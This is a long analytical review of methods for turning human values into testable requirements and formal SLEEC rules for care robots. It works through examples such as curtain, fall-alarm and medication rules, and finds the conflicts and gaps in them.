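A team that buys an existing robot can start from its features and work back to the values behind them. IoF2020's *Integrate values in your design*, a practitioners' guide from a European project on farming technology, recommends looking for the reasons behind an existing system's features and revising the features if necessary. When working in the other direction, from values to requirements, it is easy to stop before the requirements are specific enough to test, as the guide's own example does. For a system that should respect users' autonomy, its "design requirements" include showing the pros and cons of different options. A tester would still need to know which options, how many, and how to tell whether users had understood them.

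### Starting from the care practice

A values hierarchy does not determine which values belong at the top. Van de Poel warns against accepting stakeholders' values uncritically, because some people consider it important to treat others differently by race or gender, and that does not make discrimination morally valuable. *Value Sensitive Design to Achieve the UN SDGs with AI* describes a similar criticism, that value-sensitive design lacks a clear method for distinguishing moral values from mere preferences.

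For care robots, the ethicist van Wynsberghe proposed care-centred value-sensitive design, which fixes four values in advance. They come from Joan Tronto's account of care, in which each value guides one stage of care. *Emotional Labor and the Problem of Exploitation in Roboticized Care Practices* matches attentiveness to noticing a need, responsibility to taking it on, competence to giving the care, and responsiveness to receiving it. Responsiveness concerns the reaction of the person cared for, which guides what happens next.

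The method starts from a care practice, meaning the attitudes, actions and interactions through which people in a care setting put these values into effect. Designers start there because, according to *When Should We Use Care Robots?*, they need to understand an activity and each person's role in it before they decide what a robot should be able to do. *Designing for Human Rights in AI* gives the example of lifting a patient out of bed, taken from work by Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe. The visible goal is to raise the patient safely, at a suitable angle and speed, and put them in a wheelchair. But lifting also helps the nurse and patient build a relationship, and patients who trust their nurse are more likely to be honest about symptoms and take their medication. An engineer who started with the robot would probably specify the angle and speed but overlook the relationship.

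Van Wynsberghe's method has six steps. Designers describe the practice without the robot and analyse its values, roles and responsibilities. They then describe the robot and analyse the practice again with the robot in it. They compare the two analyses and make recommendations. Outside healthcare, van Wynsberghe applies the method only where a robot enters a practice that qualifies as a care practice.

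Fixing the values keeps discrimination off the list, but it can also exclude other values. Privacy is not among the four, so a team that relied on them alone might have trouble explaining what was wrong with Mr A's camera. *Value Sensitive Design to Achieve the UN SDGs with AI* objects that the framework concentrates on the caregiver and the person receiving care, and neglects the health system and the companies that supply the robots. The paper proposes adding values from European guidelines on trustworthy AI. Van Wynsberghe's later work with Santoni de Sio also leaves room for other values, such as individual autonomy.

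The method was also rarely tested in practice for a long time. In 2024, *From care practices to speculative vignettes* described it as widely acclaimed but reported no known empirical study that had followed it. Landuyt (2026) then tried it in a master's thesis, *From Moral Will to Moral Skill*, at a small Dutch robotics company, on a wheeled TIAGo robot meant to carry supplies through hospital corridors.

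Landuyt found that engineers and care staff used the same words for different things. For an engineer, responsiveness meant that the robot clicks when you press a button. A nurse saw responsiveness when patients started talking back to the robot. Responsibility meant legal liability to engineers and relief from work to nurses. The interviews covered only four engineers, all at one company, so they can't establish how the two professions think in general. But they show how a team can agree on a list of values without agreeing on what the engineers should build.

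To connect the two vocabularies, Landuyt added a values hierarchy to van Wynsberghe's method. Landuyt turned responsiveness into the norm of "kinematic legibility", which means people can tell from the robot's movement where it is going. This norm led to a requirement for navigation software that makes the robot's intended direction clear from its path. Landuyt turned attentiveness into a norm of giving some things the robot senses more weight than others, and then into a requirement for software that distinguishes people from obstacles and accounts for how close they are.

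Much of what the nurse meant is lost when the value is broken down into design requirements. A robot that clearly signals it will pass on the left counts as legible, even if the patient has just asked it to stop. The requirements in the bottom layer also aren't testable yet, because Landuyt used them to choose between navigation programs. The numbers came from separate measures, such as how often the robot came within 0.45 metres of someone and how much distance polite navigation added to its route.

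TIAGo can slide sideways without turning, which is efficient, but people use a robot's rotation to predict where it will go. Landuyt therefore made it turn before moving off. The hierarchy records this reason. Without that record, an engineer who found the restriction in the software a year later might remove it as a waste of time.

Landuyt also found a gap in the original method. It goes from describing a robot to analysing its effect on care, with no step for building or adapting the robot, which is where one of the engineers said problems arose. The navigation software that Landuyt inherited already gave a fixed weight of 11 to keeping to the side on which the robot had begun to pass someone, and 2 to making progress towards its destination. Landuyt takes this to mean that the robot valued politeness 5.5 times as highly as efficiency. That is too exact, because the effect of a weight also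 depends on the size of the quantity it multiplies. But the weights affected how the robot treated people, were not based on the interviews, and could be changed only by editing the source code. Landuyt's revised method includes a development phase in which engineers record such choices.

### A numbered register of values

IEEE 7000-2021, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, gives companies a more formal procedure. Spiekermann and Winkler (2022) explain the procedure in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*. Both belonged to the group that wrote the standard, and Spiekermann was the group's vice-chair, so theirs is an insiders' account.

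The project team and a broad group of stakeholders begin with three questions about what would happen if many people used the system. The first, from utilitarianism, is which human, social and economic values it would help or harm. The second, from virtue ethics, is how it would affect people's character in the long run. The third, from duty ethics, is which of their personal principles that they want society to keep would be affected. The standard encourages a fourth question where the local culture has another ethical tradition. In three case studies, each stakeholder named 16 to 19 values on average in response to these questions. For a telemedicine start-up in Vienna, students found 54 ways the platform could violate values and 63 values it could promote.

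The team groups this material into core values, which matter for their own sake, and value qualities, the particular forms those values take. For example, someone who does not want a voice assistant's maker to sell their recordings has named a quality of privacy. The team then uses law and philosophy to add qualities that nobody mentioned.

Spiekermann and Winkler advise against starting from a ready-made list of values. They describe students who assessed a system for tracking customers inside a fashion shop aimed at older people. One group, which had read a list of values that included privacy, identified it as the main ethical issue. Another group, which had read no list but had visited the shop and talked to customers, concluded that helpfulness, such as getting an assistant quickly, mattered most. The comparison is a good argument for visiting the shop, but because the groups differed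 in more than the list, it doesn't show that the list alone made the difference.

Executives and stakeholder representatives next rank the core values by criteria that include the organisation's principles, the environment, existing ethical guidelines, law and human-rights agreements. In the shop, the last two could move privacy back above helpfulness, regardless of what the customers said.

Each pair of core value and value quality then becomes an ethical value requirement. *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (2020), an earlier account of the approach, presents these requirements as the missing link between stakeholders' values and technical design. For informed consent, Spiekermann and Winkler suggest requiring that users can consent easily, with information that is instantly accessible and understandable to laypeople. They recommend adding measurable thresholds where possible.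 Some requirements concern the organisation instead of the technology. For example, a help button in a shop or a fall alarm at night is useless without staff to answer it.

For the technical part, engineers identify threats, which are things that could prevent the system from meeting each requirement. They then develop system requirements, called controls, to deal with them. With the home robot, one threat to informed consent is that the cleaner arrives while the robot is recording. As a control, the robot could pause whenever it counts more people in the room than have consented. This avoids face recognition, but it fails if the woman goes out and leaves the cleaner alone with the robot. For high-risk systems, the team also assesses how likely each threat is and how much damage it could do, and documents the risk that remains.

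The team records and numbers the whole chain in a Value Register, so that a reader can trace a control back to its ethical value requirement, value quality and core value. The register also includes the organisation's reasons for making or rejecting decisions.

This thoroughness is demanding. The technology chief of UNICEF's Yoma platform, one of the case studies, estimated that the method would change 80–85% of how one designs a system, though he would use it again. In the telemedicine case, the business purpose was already fixed, and managers were reluctant to change it. Spiekermann and Winkler also report that the method finds ten times as many potential harms as ordinary development. That figure comes from Spiekermann's own research group, and finding more potential harms does not necessarily make the product better. Their examples are mostly apps and online platforms, so they offer little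 evidence of how well the process works for a robot that moves among people.

### Goals with a source and a formal condition

Ethical value requirements are still sentences, which software cannot check for contradictions. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) therefore represents values in a goal model, a diagram engineers use to break a system's purposes into tasks. The model contains functional goals for what the system does, adaptation goals for how it adjusts to change, and normative goals for the values it must uphold.

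The example is a body sensor network, which monitors a patient's vital signs and detects emergencies. Patients can consent to full or partial monitoring and change their minds later. The main entries for the goal "Vital Signs Consent" are as follows.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | Healthcare and data-protection regulations; medical ethics |
| Class | Ethical, legal and social |
| Principle | Autonomy |
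| Proxy (something the system can detect or do that stands in for the principle) | Assent or consent |
| Condition | The patient knows the purpose and protocol, and consents to full tracking |
| Definition in words | Restrict monitoring to the vital signs that the patient has authorised |
| Formal definition | For every sensor s: if ConsentStatus = Full and s is not in AuthorizedSensors, then not Monitor(s) |

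The last two rows do not match because the definition in words covers every patient, while the formal one applies only when consent is full. Under partial consent, the formula's "if" part is false, so by itself it places no limit on what the system monitors. Other tasks in the model deal with partial tracking, so the finished system may still behave correctly. But a checker that relied on this formula alone would miss a violation by the sensor a patient least wants. A reader who knows some logic could notice the mismatch by comparing the two versions side by side.

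Engineers break the goals down into tasks, such as informing the patient and obtaining consent, and specify each task's trigger, preconditions and time limit. Software then translates the model into SLEEC rules and searches them for conflicts. In the example, it found a conflict that would arise if a patient switched to partial monitoring while the system was tracking vital signs outdoors. The new consent would rule out the tracking, but stopping it would defeat the monitoring goal.

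Silva Junior and colleagues took this conflict to two requirements engineers and the engineer of the sensor network, who said that switching off the sensors would undermine the system's main function. The three agreed to anonymise the data and change how the system transmits them, and removed the requirement restricting outdoor tracking. The method allows this outcome because it treats safety as non-negotiable but permits trade-offs over autonomy and privacy.

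This outcome is worse for the patient than it may seem. The goal's principle was autonomy, and its proxy was consent. Anonymising data protects privacy, but a patient who withdraws consent to a measurement is asking the system to stop taking it. No patient took part in the negotiation, and nothing in the goal's entries would have prompted the engineers to invite one, because its source is a set of regulations and medical ethics. The session shows that the model can reveal a conflict to engineers, but not that they will resolve it as patients would want.

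### Attaching values to requirements

The *HM-Req* framework (Pfister, Breu and Vierhauser, 2026) includes people's roles in the requirements for machines, such as robots and drones, that continuously collect data about people. An engineer rewrites each requirement in a restricted form of English with 87 permitted verbs, then lists the stakeholders it affects. In the paper's example, the system tracks a factory worker's location by GPS while the worker is in a dangerous area, and the stakeholders are the worker, a manager and the product owner.

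Each stakeholder chooses one of 56 values from a classification by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz and explains the choice in a sentence. The worker chooses freedom and explains, "I do not want to be identified while being tracked." The manager chooses authority, because tracking would help find out who was accountable for an accident. The product owner chooses health, to protect the workers.

The software then scores possible conflicts. Schwartz's research placed the values on a two-dimensional map, with compatible values close together and opposed ones far apart. HM-Req measures the straight-line distance between each pair of chosen values and scales it from 0 (no conflict) to 1 (maximum conflict). The worker's and manager's values score 0.55, which is in the top quarter of possible scores, while the manager's and product owner's score about 0.27. A dashboard highlights requirements with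 a high average conflict score so the team can discuss them.

Pfister and colleagues call the score a naive baseline and warn that a low score does not rule out a conflict. They lacked Schwartz's underlying data, so the distances are imprecise. A bigger problem is that the score is based only on the labels, not on the explanations. The two nursing-home residents who disagreed about whether a robot could enter after knocking were both protecting their privacy. If they chose the same label, their score would be 0 and the dashboard would show the engineer no conflict.

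The researchers checked how many real requirements the restricted English could express by trying it on three sets they had not used to develop it.

| Test set | Requirements | Fully expressed | Partly expressed | Not expressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held back from the five collections used to develop the language | 25 | 19 (76%) | 6 (24%) | 0 |
| From other collections | 84 | 66 (78.6%) | 15 (17.9%) | 3 (3.6%) |
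| For a drone system, mostly written by a language model | 20 | 13 (65%) | 7 (35%) | 0 |

The researchers' main figure of 96.4% adds the full and partial results for the 84 requirements from other collections. Some partial results are harmless, such as a pedestrian whom the language could name only in free text, but others change the meaning. For example, a requirement that a vendor "shall be subject to" certain terms became one that the vendor "shall ensure compliance" with them. The 78.6% figure, which counts only full results, is therefore safer. The test measured only whether the language could express a requirement, not whether the attached values were right or the conflict scores useful.

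The evidence on usefulness comes from a survey of 17 researchers and engineers and an interview with one of the respondents. Sixteen of the 17 thought the dashboard would probably make value conflicts easier to detect, but they were judging a demonstration, and several had trouble writing in the restricted English. Nobody has yet reported whether factory workers would find it natural to use the 56 values to object to being tracked.

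### From a requirement back to a person

If a resident asks why a robot behaves as it does, an engineer can look up the requirement behind that behavior. The explanation the engineer can give depends on the method used to derive that requirement from a value.

| Method | What the team records | How far back the engineer can trace the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Values hierarchy | The norm and value that each requirement serves | To a value, and to a person only if the team adds one |
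| Care-centred value-sensitive design | Roles, responsibilities and care values, with and without the robot | To a role in the care practice, if the team also documents how it built the robot |
| IEEE 7000 | A numbered chain from core value to control, with reasons for decisions | To a value, which may have come from a stakeholder or from the team's own analysis |
| Goal models | Source, class, principle, proxy and formal condition | To a law, a standard or an ethical principle |
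| HM-Req | Affected stakeholders, each with a value and an explanation | To a stakeholder's role and stated reason |

HM-Req comes closest to linking a requirement to an individual person, but its links mean something different from those in a values hierarchy. The engineer starts with an existing requirement and then attaches values to it. The worker's sentence shows that the worker has a stake in GPS tracking, but the worker's values count against the requirement and did not produce it. The other methods record where a requirement came from more clearly than they record who objected to it.

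A team could get both by adding stakeholders' explanations to an IEEE 7000 register, next to the value qualities they support or oppose. It could also adopt a suggestion from HM-Req's survey and let users mark a conflict as accepted, with the reason. For the body sensor network, such an entry might have contained a patient's request to stop a measurement and the engineers' decision to continue it anonymously, so readers could see that the engineers had not granted the request.

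## Writing requirements as rules and finding where they conflict

Two requirements can both have everyone's support and still be impossible to meet together. Most people would agree that a home-care robot should call the emergency services quickly if there is a fire, and that it should listen to someone who has fallen and does not want an ambulance. If a fire starts soon after the fall, the robot may be unable to do both. A team can easily overlook such a conflict in a long list of sentences, but software can search for it if the team writes the requirements as SLEEC rules.

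SLEEC rules cover only part of what a robot does. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes them as specifying how a system should respond to particular conditions rather than its overall goals. A rule might require a dressing robot to close the curtains first, but the robot needs other software to get an arm into a sleeve. Once the rules are written, engineers still have to make the robot follow them and verify that it does.

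### From a principle to a rule

*From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) describes a five-stage process for writing the rules, using the example of a robot that helps someone dress at home. The robot has cameras, a touch screen, a speaker and voice recognition, and it can work the lights and curtains. Users, carers, lawyers, ethicists and developers should all help write its rules.

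Townsend and colleagues start by choosing the principles that matter for the robot. They take a basic list from the philosopher W. D. Ross, whose seven duties include justice, gratitude and not doing harm, and add principles from law, professional codes and local culture. They do not rank the principles, because the importance of each depends on the situation. For the dressing robot, they concentrate on autonomy, privacy and avoiding harm.

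A robot cannot detect autonomy directly, so the group next chooses proxies for each principle. The proxies for autonomy are the user's instructions and assent. The group then asks the engineers which of the robot's capabilities affect each proxy. Voice recognition, for example, lets the robot receive both instructions and assent. Some capabilities threaten a principle. Detecting movement with a camera, for instance, threatens privacy because a camera reveals more than an infrared sensor would. If a rule needs a capability that the robot lacks, the engineers must add it or the group must give up the rule.

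This produces simple preliminary rules, such as opening the curtains when the user asks. In the third stage, the group looks for ways that following a rule could violate another principle. In the fourth, it decides which principle should take priority and adds an exception, called a defeater. In the fifth, it checks whether the longer rule causes new problems, and returns to the third stage if it does. The curtain rule goes through three versions.

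| Version | What the robot does when the user asks it to open the curtains | Effect on the principles |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary rule | Opens them | Respects autonomy, but neighbours may see the user undressed |
| With one defeater | Keeps them closed if the user is undressed, and explains why | Protects privacy at the expense of autonomy, and may upset the user |
| With two defeaters | Opens them after all if the undressed user is highly distressed | Restores autonomy and prevents psychological harm at the expense of privacy |

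The final version of the rule still treats some people badly. If a woman asks the robot to open the curtains and calmly says that she is undressed and doesn't mind who sees her, it refuses unless she becomes very upset. The rule treats being undressed as a sign that she wants privacy, even though she has just said she doesn't. The group could fix this by letting the user confirm her request, which the robot's voice recognition already makes possible. Townsend and colleagues offer the example only as a proof of concept, but it shows why the people who will live with a rule should see its final wording as well as the list of principles.

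Exceptions also complicate the design, because the robot needs some way to detect when they apply. Even to follow a simple rule about curtains, it may have to analyse a user's face and voice to tell whether she is highly distressed. Townsend and colleagues point out that this could create a legal duty to tell her about the emotion recognition, so they add a rule requiring the robot to do so.

### When, then, within, unless

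To let software check the rules, the team translates them into a restricted language with the form:

**when** *trigger* **then** *response* **within** *time* **unless** *exception* **then** *other response*

A trigger is an event, such as a smoke alarm going off. The rule can also depend on measures, which are facts the robot can look up at any moment, such as whether the user is busy. Event names start with a capital letter and measure names with a lowercase letter. The time limit and the exceptions are optional, and a rule can have several exceptions.

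A programmer could write "if A and not C, then B" instead of using "unless". *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction* (Townsend, Parnell and colleagues, 2025) reports that the rule language keeps "unless" because lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists recommended it. The word also makes rules with several exceptions easier to read.

But "unless" can mislead because it introduces an exception without specifying what happens then. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome". The speaker could add that Ana may attend remotely from Rome without contradicting this sentence, though most people would take it to mean that she will miss the meeting if she is there. In the same way, "open the curtains unless the user is undressed" removes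 the robot's duty to open the curtains when the user is undressed, but does not forbid the robot from opening them. A team that wants the curtains to stay closed has to add "then do not open the curtains".

Several exceptions in a row can also be ambiguous. Suppose a robot's rule is "open the curtains on request, unless the user is undressed, in which case keep them closed, unless she is highly distressed, in which case call a nurse." The rule doesn't make clear what the robot should do if she is dressed but highly distressed. Troquard and colleagues apply the second exception only if the first one applies, so the robot opens the curtains. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) instead applies the outermost exception that is true, which appears to mean that the robot calls a nurse. Both readings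 give the same result for the original curtain rule, so a team could test that rule thoroughly without noticing the difference.

### Three rules for a home-care robot

Calinescu and colleagues demonstrate the language with ALMI, a project that programmed a TIAGo robot to help someone with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. Potential users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona helped define the robot's two tasks: assisting with a simple pasta dish and calling for help in an emergency. Three of ALMI's rules follow.

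| Rule | When | Then | Within | Unless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | MealTime | InformUser | 10 minutes | userOccupied, then RemindLater |
| R2 | SmokeDetectorAlarm | CallEmergencySupport | 2 minutes | (no exception) |
| R3 | HumanOnFloor | CallEmergencySupport | 4 minutes | not humanAssents, then not CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes |

R1 requires the robot to remind the user about a meal, or to postpone the reminder if she is busy. R2 requires it to call for help after a smoke alarm. In R3, assent is the proxy for autonomy. The rule requires a call for help after a fall, but forbids any call for four minutes if the user does not assent.

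R2 and R3 can conflict. Suppose a man falls at minute 0 and refuses help, so that the robot may not call until *D* minutes have passed. A smoke alarm goes off *t* minutes after the fall, and R2 now requires a call by minute *t* + 2. The robot cannot obey both rules if the whole period for making the call lies inside the ban, which happens when

*t* + 2 ≤ *D*

With the four-minute ban in the table, the rules conflict whenever the alarm goes off in the first two minutes after the fall. If it goes off at minute 1, the robot has to call by minute 3 but is not allowed to call until minute 4. If it goes off at minute 3, the robot can obey both rules by calling between minutes 4 and 5.

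Calinescu and colleagues' discussion differs slightly from their table. The discussion gives the ban as three minutes and says that an alarm within three minutes of the fall causes the conflict, but by the formula, a three-minute ban conflicts only with alarms in the first minute. They resolve the conflict by shortening the ban to one minute, which works with either figure because no alarm at or after the fall can then satisfy *t* + 2 ≤ 1. Any ban shorter than two minutes would also work. A two-minute ban would still conflict with an alarm at the moment of the fall, at least if "within" includes the last instant of the period, as it does in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024).

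The rules can still conflict if the smoke alarm goes off before the man falls. If the robot delays its call and he falls and refuses help 90 seconds after the alarm, the robot has 30 seconds left to call, all of them inside the one-minute ban. The shorter ban therefore prevents a conflict in this case only if the robot calls before he falls.

The repaired rules no longer conflict logically, but the result still isn't sensible. If the alarm sounds just as the man falls, the robot obeys both rules by waiting a minute before it reports the fire. The conflict was rare, but the shorter ban applies to every fall. Even when there is no fire, it weakens the man's refusal, because R3 now lets the robot call after one minute instead of four.

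An exception for smoke would be harder to write than it looks because, in Feng and colleagues' version of the logic, an exception depends on the facts at the moment of the trigger. A smoke exception would therefore cover a man who falls during a fire, but not one who falls a minute before it starts. For the same reason, the ban would still apply if a man refused help and then changed his mind. Giving R2 priority over R3 would solve the fire problem, and Calinescu and colleagues do this when they describe how the robot would enforce the rules.

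### The person who cannot answer

R3 has a worse fault, which does not involve any other rule. An unconscious person cannot assent, so the measure *humanAssents* is false and the robot must not call for help. Calinescu and colleagues conclude that the robot could never call for an unresponsive person. Strictly, the ban ends after four minutes, but even then no rule requires the robot to call an ambulance for the people who most need one.

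The fault comes from the proxy. "Does not assent" covers a man who says no, a man who is unconscious and perhaps a man whom the robot did not hear. Only the first of them is exercising his autonomy. Calinescu and colleagues add a measure called *userResponsive*, so that the ban applies only if the person is responsive and does not assent. With both repairs, R3 becomes:

| When | Then | Within | Unless |
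|---|---|---|---|
| HumanOnFloor | CallEmergencySupport | 4 minutes | not humanAssents and userResponsive, then not CallEmergencySupport within 1 minute |

The robot now needs a way to tell whether someone is responsive. Calinescu and colleagues suggest that it could ask "Are you okay?" and use machine learning to recognise a response. But a woman who has had a stroke might groan or answer in a confused way, and the robot could classify her as responsive but not assenting. The team could avoid this by replacing "does not assent" with "clearly refuses", so that the robot would call an ambulance whenever it was unsure. It would then sometimes call one for people who had said no indistinctly, but most people would probably prefer that to the robot failing to call when someone needed help.

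### How software finds the problems

Calinescu and colleagues describe two ways to check SLEEC rules. The first is model checking, in which software systematically explores the sequences of events a system could go through. The software turns each rule into a small process that responds to events and clock ticks, then runs two of these processes together and searches for a point at which the robot cannot obey both rules. It can also find pairs in which obeying one rule always means obeying the other.

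The second is satisfiability checking, which tests whether there is a timeline in which the robot breaks none of the rules. A timeline lists events, their times and the values of the measures. Feng and colleagues look for five kinds of problem by checking whether certain timelines exist. Most of their examples concern a care robot.

| Problem | What the software checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict in every case | Whether a rule can ever apply without the robot breaking some rule | One rule requires the robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a dressed user's request; another forbids it for 40 minutes after any request |
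| Conflict in some situations | Whether events can leave the robot with no way to obey every rule | A smoke alarm shortly after a refused offer of help |
| Redundancy | Whether the other rules already guarantee what this one requires | A 30-minute limit for opening the curtains, when other rules already lead to opening them within 20 |
| Gap | Whether something that stakeholders want to prevent can happen although the robot obeys every rule | Rules that never forbid opening the curtains while the user is undressed |
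| Over-restriction | Whether the rules rule out something the robot is supposed to do | After a fall, the robot must call support within 10 minutes and leave within 15 minutes of the call, but it should stay for at least 30 |

The rules have a gap if something unwanted happens in a timeline that obeys them all. The software can then show the team that timeline as an example. The rules are too restrictive if the robot cannot do its job in any timeline that obeys them all. In that case there is no example to show, so the software proves that no such timeline exists and uses the proof to highlight the parts of the rules that are responsible.

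The last row of the table also shows why it helps to check all the rules together. The robot must leave within 25 minutes of the fall, because 10 + 15 = 25. Suppose the team added a third rule requiring the robot to stay for 30 minutes. After a fall, the robot could obey any two of the rules, for example by calling support and staying, or by staying and never calling, but not all three. A check that compares only pairs of rules might miss this conflict.

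Feng and colleagues' search finds only some situational conflicts, so a set of rules that passes may still contain some. Troquard and colleagues prove that deciding whether a set of SLEEC rules implies a given obligation is coNP-complete, so no known method is guaranteed to be fast for every large set of rules, although many sets may be easy in practice.

The software also finds gaps only for concerns that someone has written down. If nobody thinks of an unconscious user, the software won't check whether the rules cover one. A redundant rule may be worth keeping. Feng and colleagues mention that a social norm of respecting patients' privacy may overlap with data-protection law. If the team deletes the norm as redundant and the law later changes, patients lose a protection that they may have asked for themselves.

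### Results from nine systems

Feng and colleagues tried satisfiability checking on nine systems, at stages from early design to deployment. The stakeholders who wrote the rules were an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers.

| System | Purpose | Rules | Defeaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALMI | Helps elderly and disabled people at home | 39 | 8 |
| DressAssist | Helps people dress | 31 | 39 |
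| BSN | Monitors patients with body sensors | 29 | 4 |
| SafeSCAD | Monitors whether a driver is paying attention | 28 | 3 |
| DAISY | Guides patients through emergency-department triage | 26 | 20 |
| DPA | Checks data-processing agreements against the GDPR | 26 | 4 |
| CSI-Cobot | Keeps people safe around factory robots | 20 | 8 |
| AutoCar | Gives priority to emergency vehicles | 19 | 20 |
| ASPEN | Diagnoses and treats tree diseases | 15 | 5 |
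| Total | | 233 | 111 |

The number of defeaters varies a lot. DressAssist has more defeaters than rules, probably because dressing someone involves privacy, comfort and consent at once, whereas a contract-checking program rarely needs exceptions for people's feelings.

Feng and colleagues report 62 problems in 233 rules, or roughly one for every four. The stakeholders had already reviewed the rules by hand and agreed on them, so this is good evidence that people overlook such problems. It is weaker evidence of how serious the problems were, because the total includes both dangerous conflicts and harmless repetition. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025), a later paper, also describes 233 rules but counts only 40 problems, and does not explain the difference.

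The stakeholders co-authored Feng and colleagues' paper, although they had not developed the method. None of them took part as a user of the systems. The results therefore show that a lawyer and an engineer can use this software to find faults in their rules, but they do not show whether a care-home resident could do the same.

Kolyakov and colleagues found that even the professionals had trouble. The first version of the software did not point out typing errors or undefined events, so people had to guess what was wrong. Its explanations also listed the value of every measure at every moment, though most were irrelevant. The researchers added error messages and automatic completion, and limited the explanations to the relevant measures.

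A philosopher, a psychologist, a doctor and a software engineer tested the new version. Each used the old version on some systems and the new one on others. All four resolved conflicts in 23% to 60% less time with the new version, and they also dealt with gaps faster. However, some of the difference may be due to the systems, because nobody used both versions on the same system.

The new explanations were less useful for filling gaps than for repairing conflicts. They listed the existing rules that mentioned the relevant events, which helped when there were three such rules but not much when there were nine. This is not surprising, because people repairing a conflict can start from the rules that cause it, while people filling a gap may have to think of a new rule.

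### When someone refuses medicine

In a 2025 example from Townsend and colleagues, a care robot reminds someone to take their medicine and the person refuses. Respect for autonomy is a reason to accept the refusal, and preventing harm is a reason not to. Townsend and colleagues resolve the conflict by giving priority to preventing harm when the medicine is critical, such as insulin, and to autonomy when it is not, such as a vitamin tablet.

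The researchers map the decision as a ladder that goes up from noticing the situation to weighing the goals, then down to carrying out a choice. The robot handles the lower levels, such as noticing that a dose is due. People weigh the goals in advance, and the robot only applies their choice. The researchers recommend that people do this behind the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", without knowing what their own position will be. Someone who might be either the nurse or the patient has a reason to consider the interests of both.

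The paper gives the resulting rules first in words and then in the SLEEC language. The two versions require different behaviour.

| Medicine the person refuses | Rule in words | Rule in the SLEEC language |
|---|---|---|
| Critical, high urgency | Give it and call support immediately | Give it and call support within 1 minute |
| Critical, medium urgency | Wait 2 hours, then give it and call support | Give it and call support within 1 minute |
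| Critical, low urgency | Wait 2 hours, then give it and call support | Give it and call support at any time within 2 hours |
| Not critical | Do not give it; count the refusal | Count the refusal |
| Not critical, tenth refusal in a row | Call support and restart the count | Call support and restart the count |

For low-urgency medicine, the SLEEC version matches the ladder, which allows the robot to try again at any time in the next two hours, but the wording about waiting differs from both. For medium-urgency medicine, the SLEEC version omits a category that the version in words includes, so the robot has one minute instead of two hours. The SLEEC version also doesn't forbid the robot from giving non-critical medicine after a refusal, although the refusal was supposed to decide the matter.

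A search for conflicts would not reveal these differences, because the SLEEC rules do not contradict each other. A search for gaps could reveal them, but only if someone had written down "the robot gives a vitamin tablet to a person who refused it" as a concern. The surest way to catch them is for the people who agreed on the rules in words to check the SLEEC version case by case, as in the table, because they can notice that two hours has become one minute without knowing any logic.

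The rules also need more discussion. They require the robot to give critical medicine to someone who has just refused it, but the paper does not explain how. A person can refuse vitamins, but refusing insulin changes nothing except perhaps when the robot gives it. Patients might well object, but the case is hypothetical, and the researchers leave consulting stakeholders to future work.

### Degrees of being dressed

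SLEEC rules often treat a condition as either true or false, although people can be partly dressed or somewhat distressed. In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, Assadi and Inverardi (2026) therefore rewrite the curtain rule with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree from 0 to 1.

The user scores each kind of clothing by how dressed it makes her feel and sets a threshold, such as 0.8. In one example, a top scores 0.4, trousers or a skirt 0.5 and a full-length dress 1. A T-shirt and trousers add up to 0.9, so the robot treats her as dressed. In another, one sock and a hat score 0.23, so the robot treats her as not dressed. A second pair of socks adds nothing, because only the highest score for each kind of clothing counts.

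For distress, the robot uses the person's age, blood pressure, heart rate and temperature. A set of rules links combinations of these to low, medium or high distress, with typical values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The robot works out how well the measurements match each rule and takes a weighted average:

*D\** = (*D*₁*w*₁ + *D*₂*w*₂ + …) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + …)

Here *Dᵢ* is the level of distress that rule *i* assigns, and *wᵢ* is how well the measurements match that rule. If they match a "medium" rule to degree 0.55 and a "high" rule to degree 0.45, the result is 0.5 × 0.55 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.635, the same value as in Assadi and Inverardi's example. They set the threshold for high distress at 0.6, so the robot opens the curtains even if the user is undressed.

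The clothing scores are an improvement for users, who can decide for themselves what counts as dressed, because standards of modesty differ between people and cultures. The distress score is less convincing. A value of 0.635 is slightly closer to medium distress than to high, so the result depends on where the researchers put the threshold. The robot still has to open the curtains or leave them closed, and the difference between a score of 0.59 and one of 0.61 will determine which it does. Heart rate and temperature are also poor proxies for distress about the curtains, since exertion or a fever can raise both.

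Assadi and Inverardi also replace "unless" with "if, then, else", which avoids the ambiguity that several exceptions can create. Their version leaves out the robot's explanation of why it is keeping the curtains closed, which Townsend and colleagues had included in 2022 so that the user would understand the refusal. Assadi and Inverardi worked through the example on paper and did not test it with users, who might have noticed that the explanation was missing.

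### Circumstances that no rule mentions

One objection to this approach is that no finite set of rules can cover every circumstance. Alan Turing made this point about rules for human conduct in 1950, and both Townsend and colleagues and Calinescu and colleagues quote him. Townsend and colleagues also cite the philosopher John Horty, who doubts that anyone could formulate a moral rule with all its exceptions, let alone learn it or reason with it. Other philosophers think a principle can be complete if it includes a general clause covering all relevant exceptions, but an engineer couldn't use such a clause because a robot can't test for "any other good reason".

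The objection is partly wrong about robots, because a robot can respond only to differences it can detect, and those are limited in number. ALMI's rules use 15 measures. If each could only be true or false, there would be 2¹⁵ = 32,768 combinations, and a rule with a default response covers all of them. R3 always specified a response when someone fell, but that response was wrong for an unconscious person.

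The more serious difficulty is that situations which differ morally can look the same to the robot. A rule based on *humanAssents* alone could not have distinguished a man who refused help from one who was unconscious. The team had to notice the difference and give the robot a way to detect it. People who know the setting can often identify a missing measure that can't be found through logic. A nurse, for example, would probably have asked at once what happens when the person doesn't answer.

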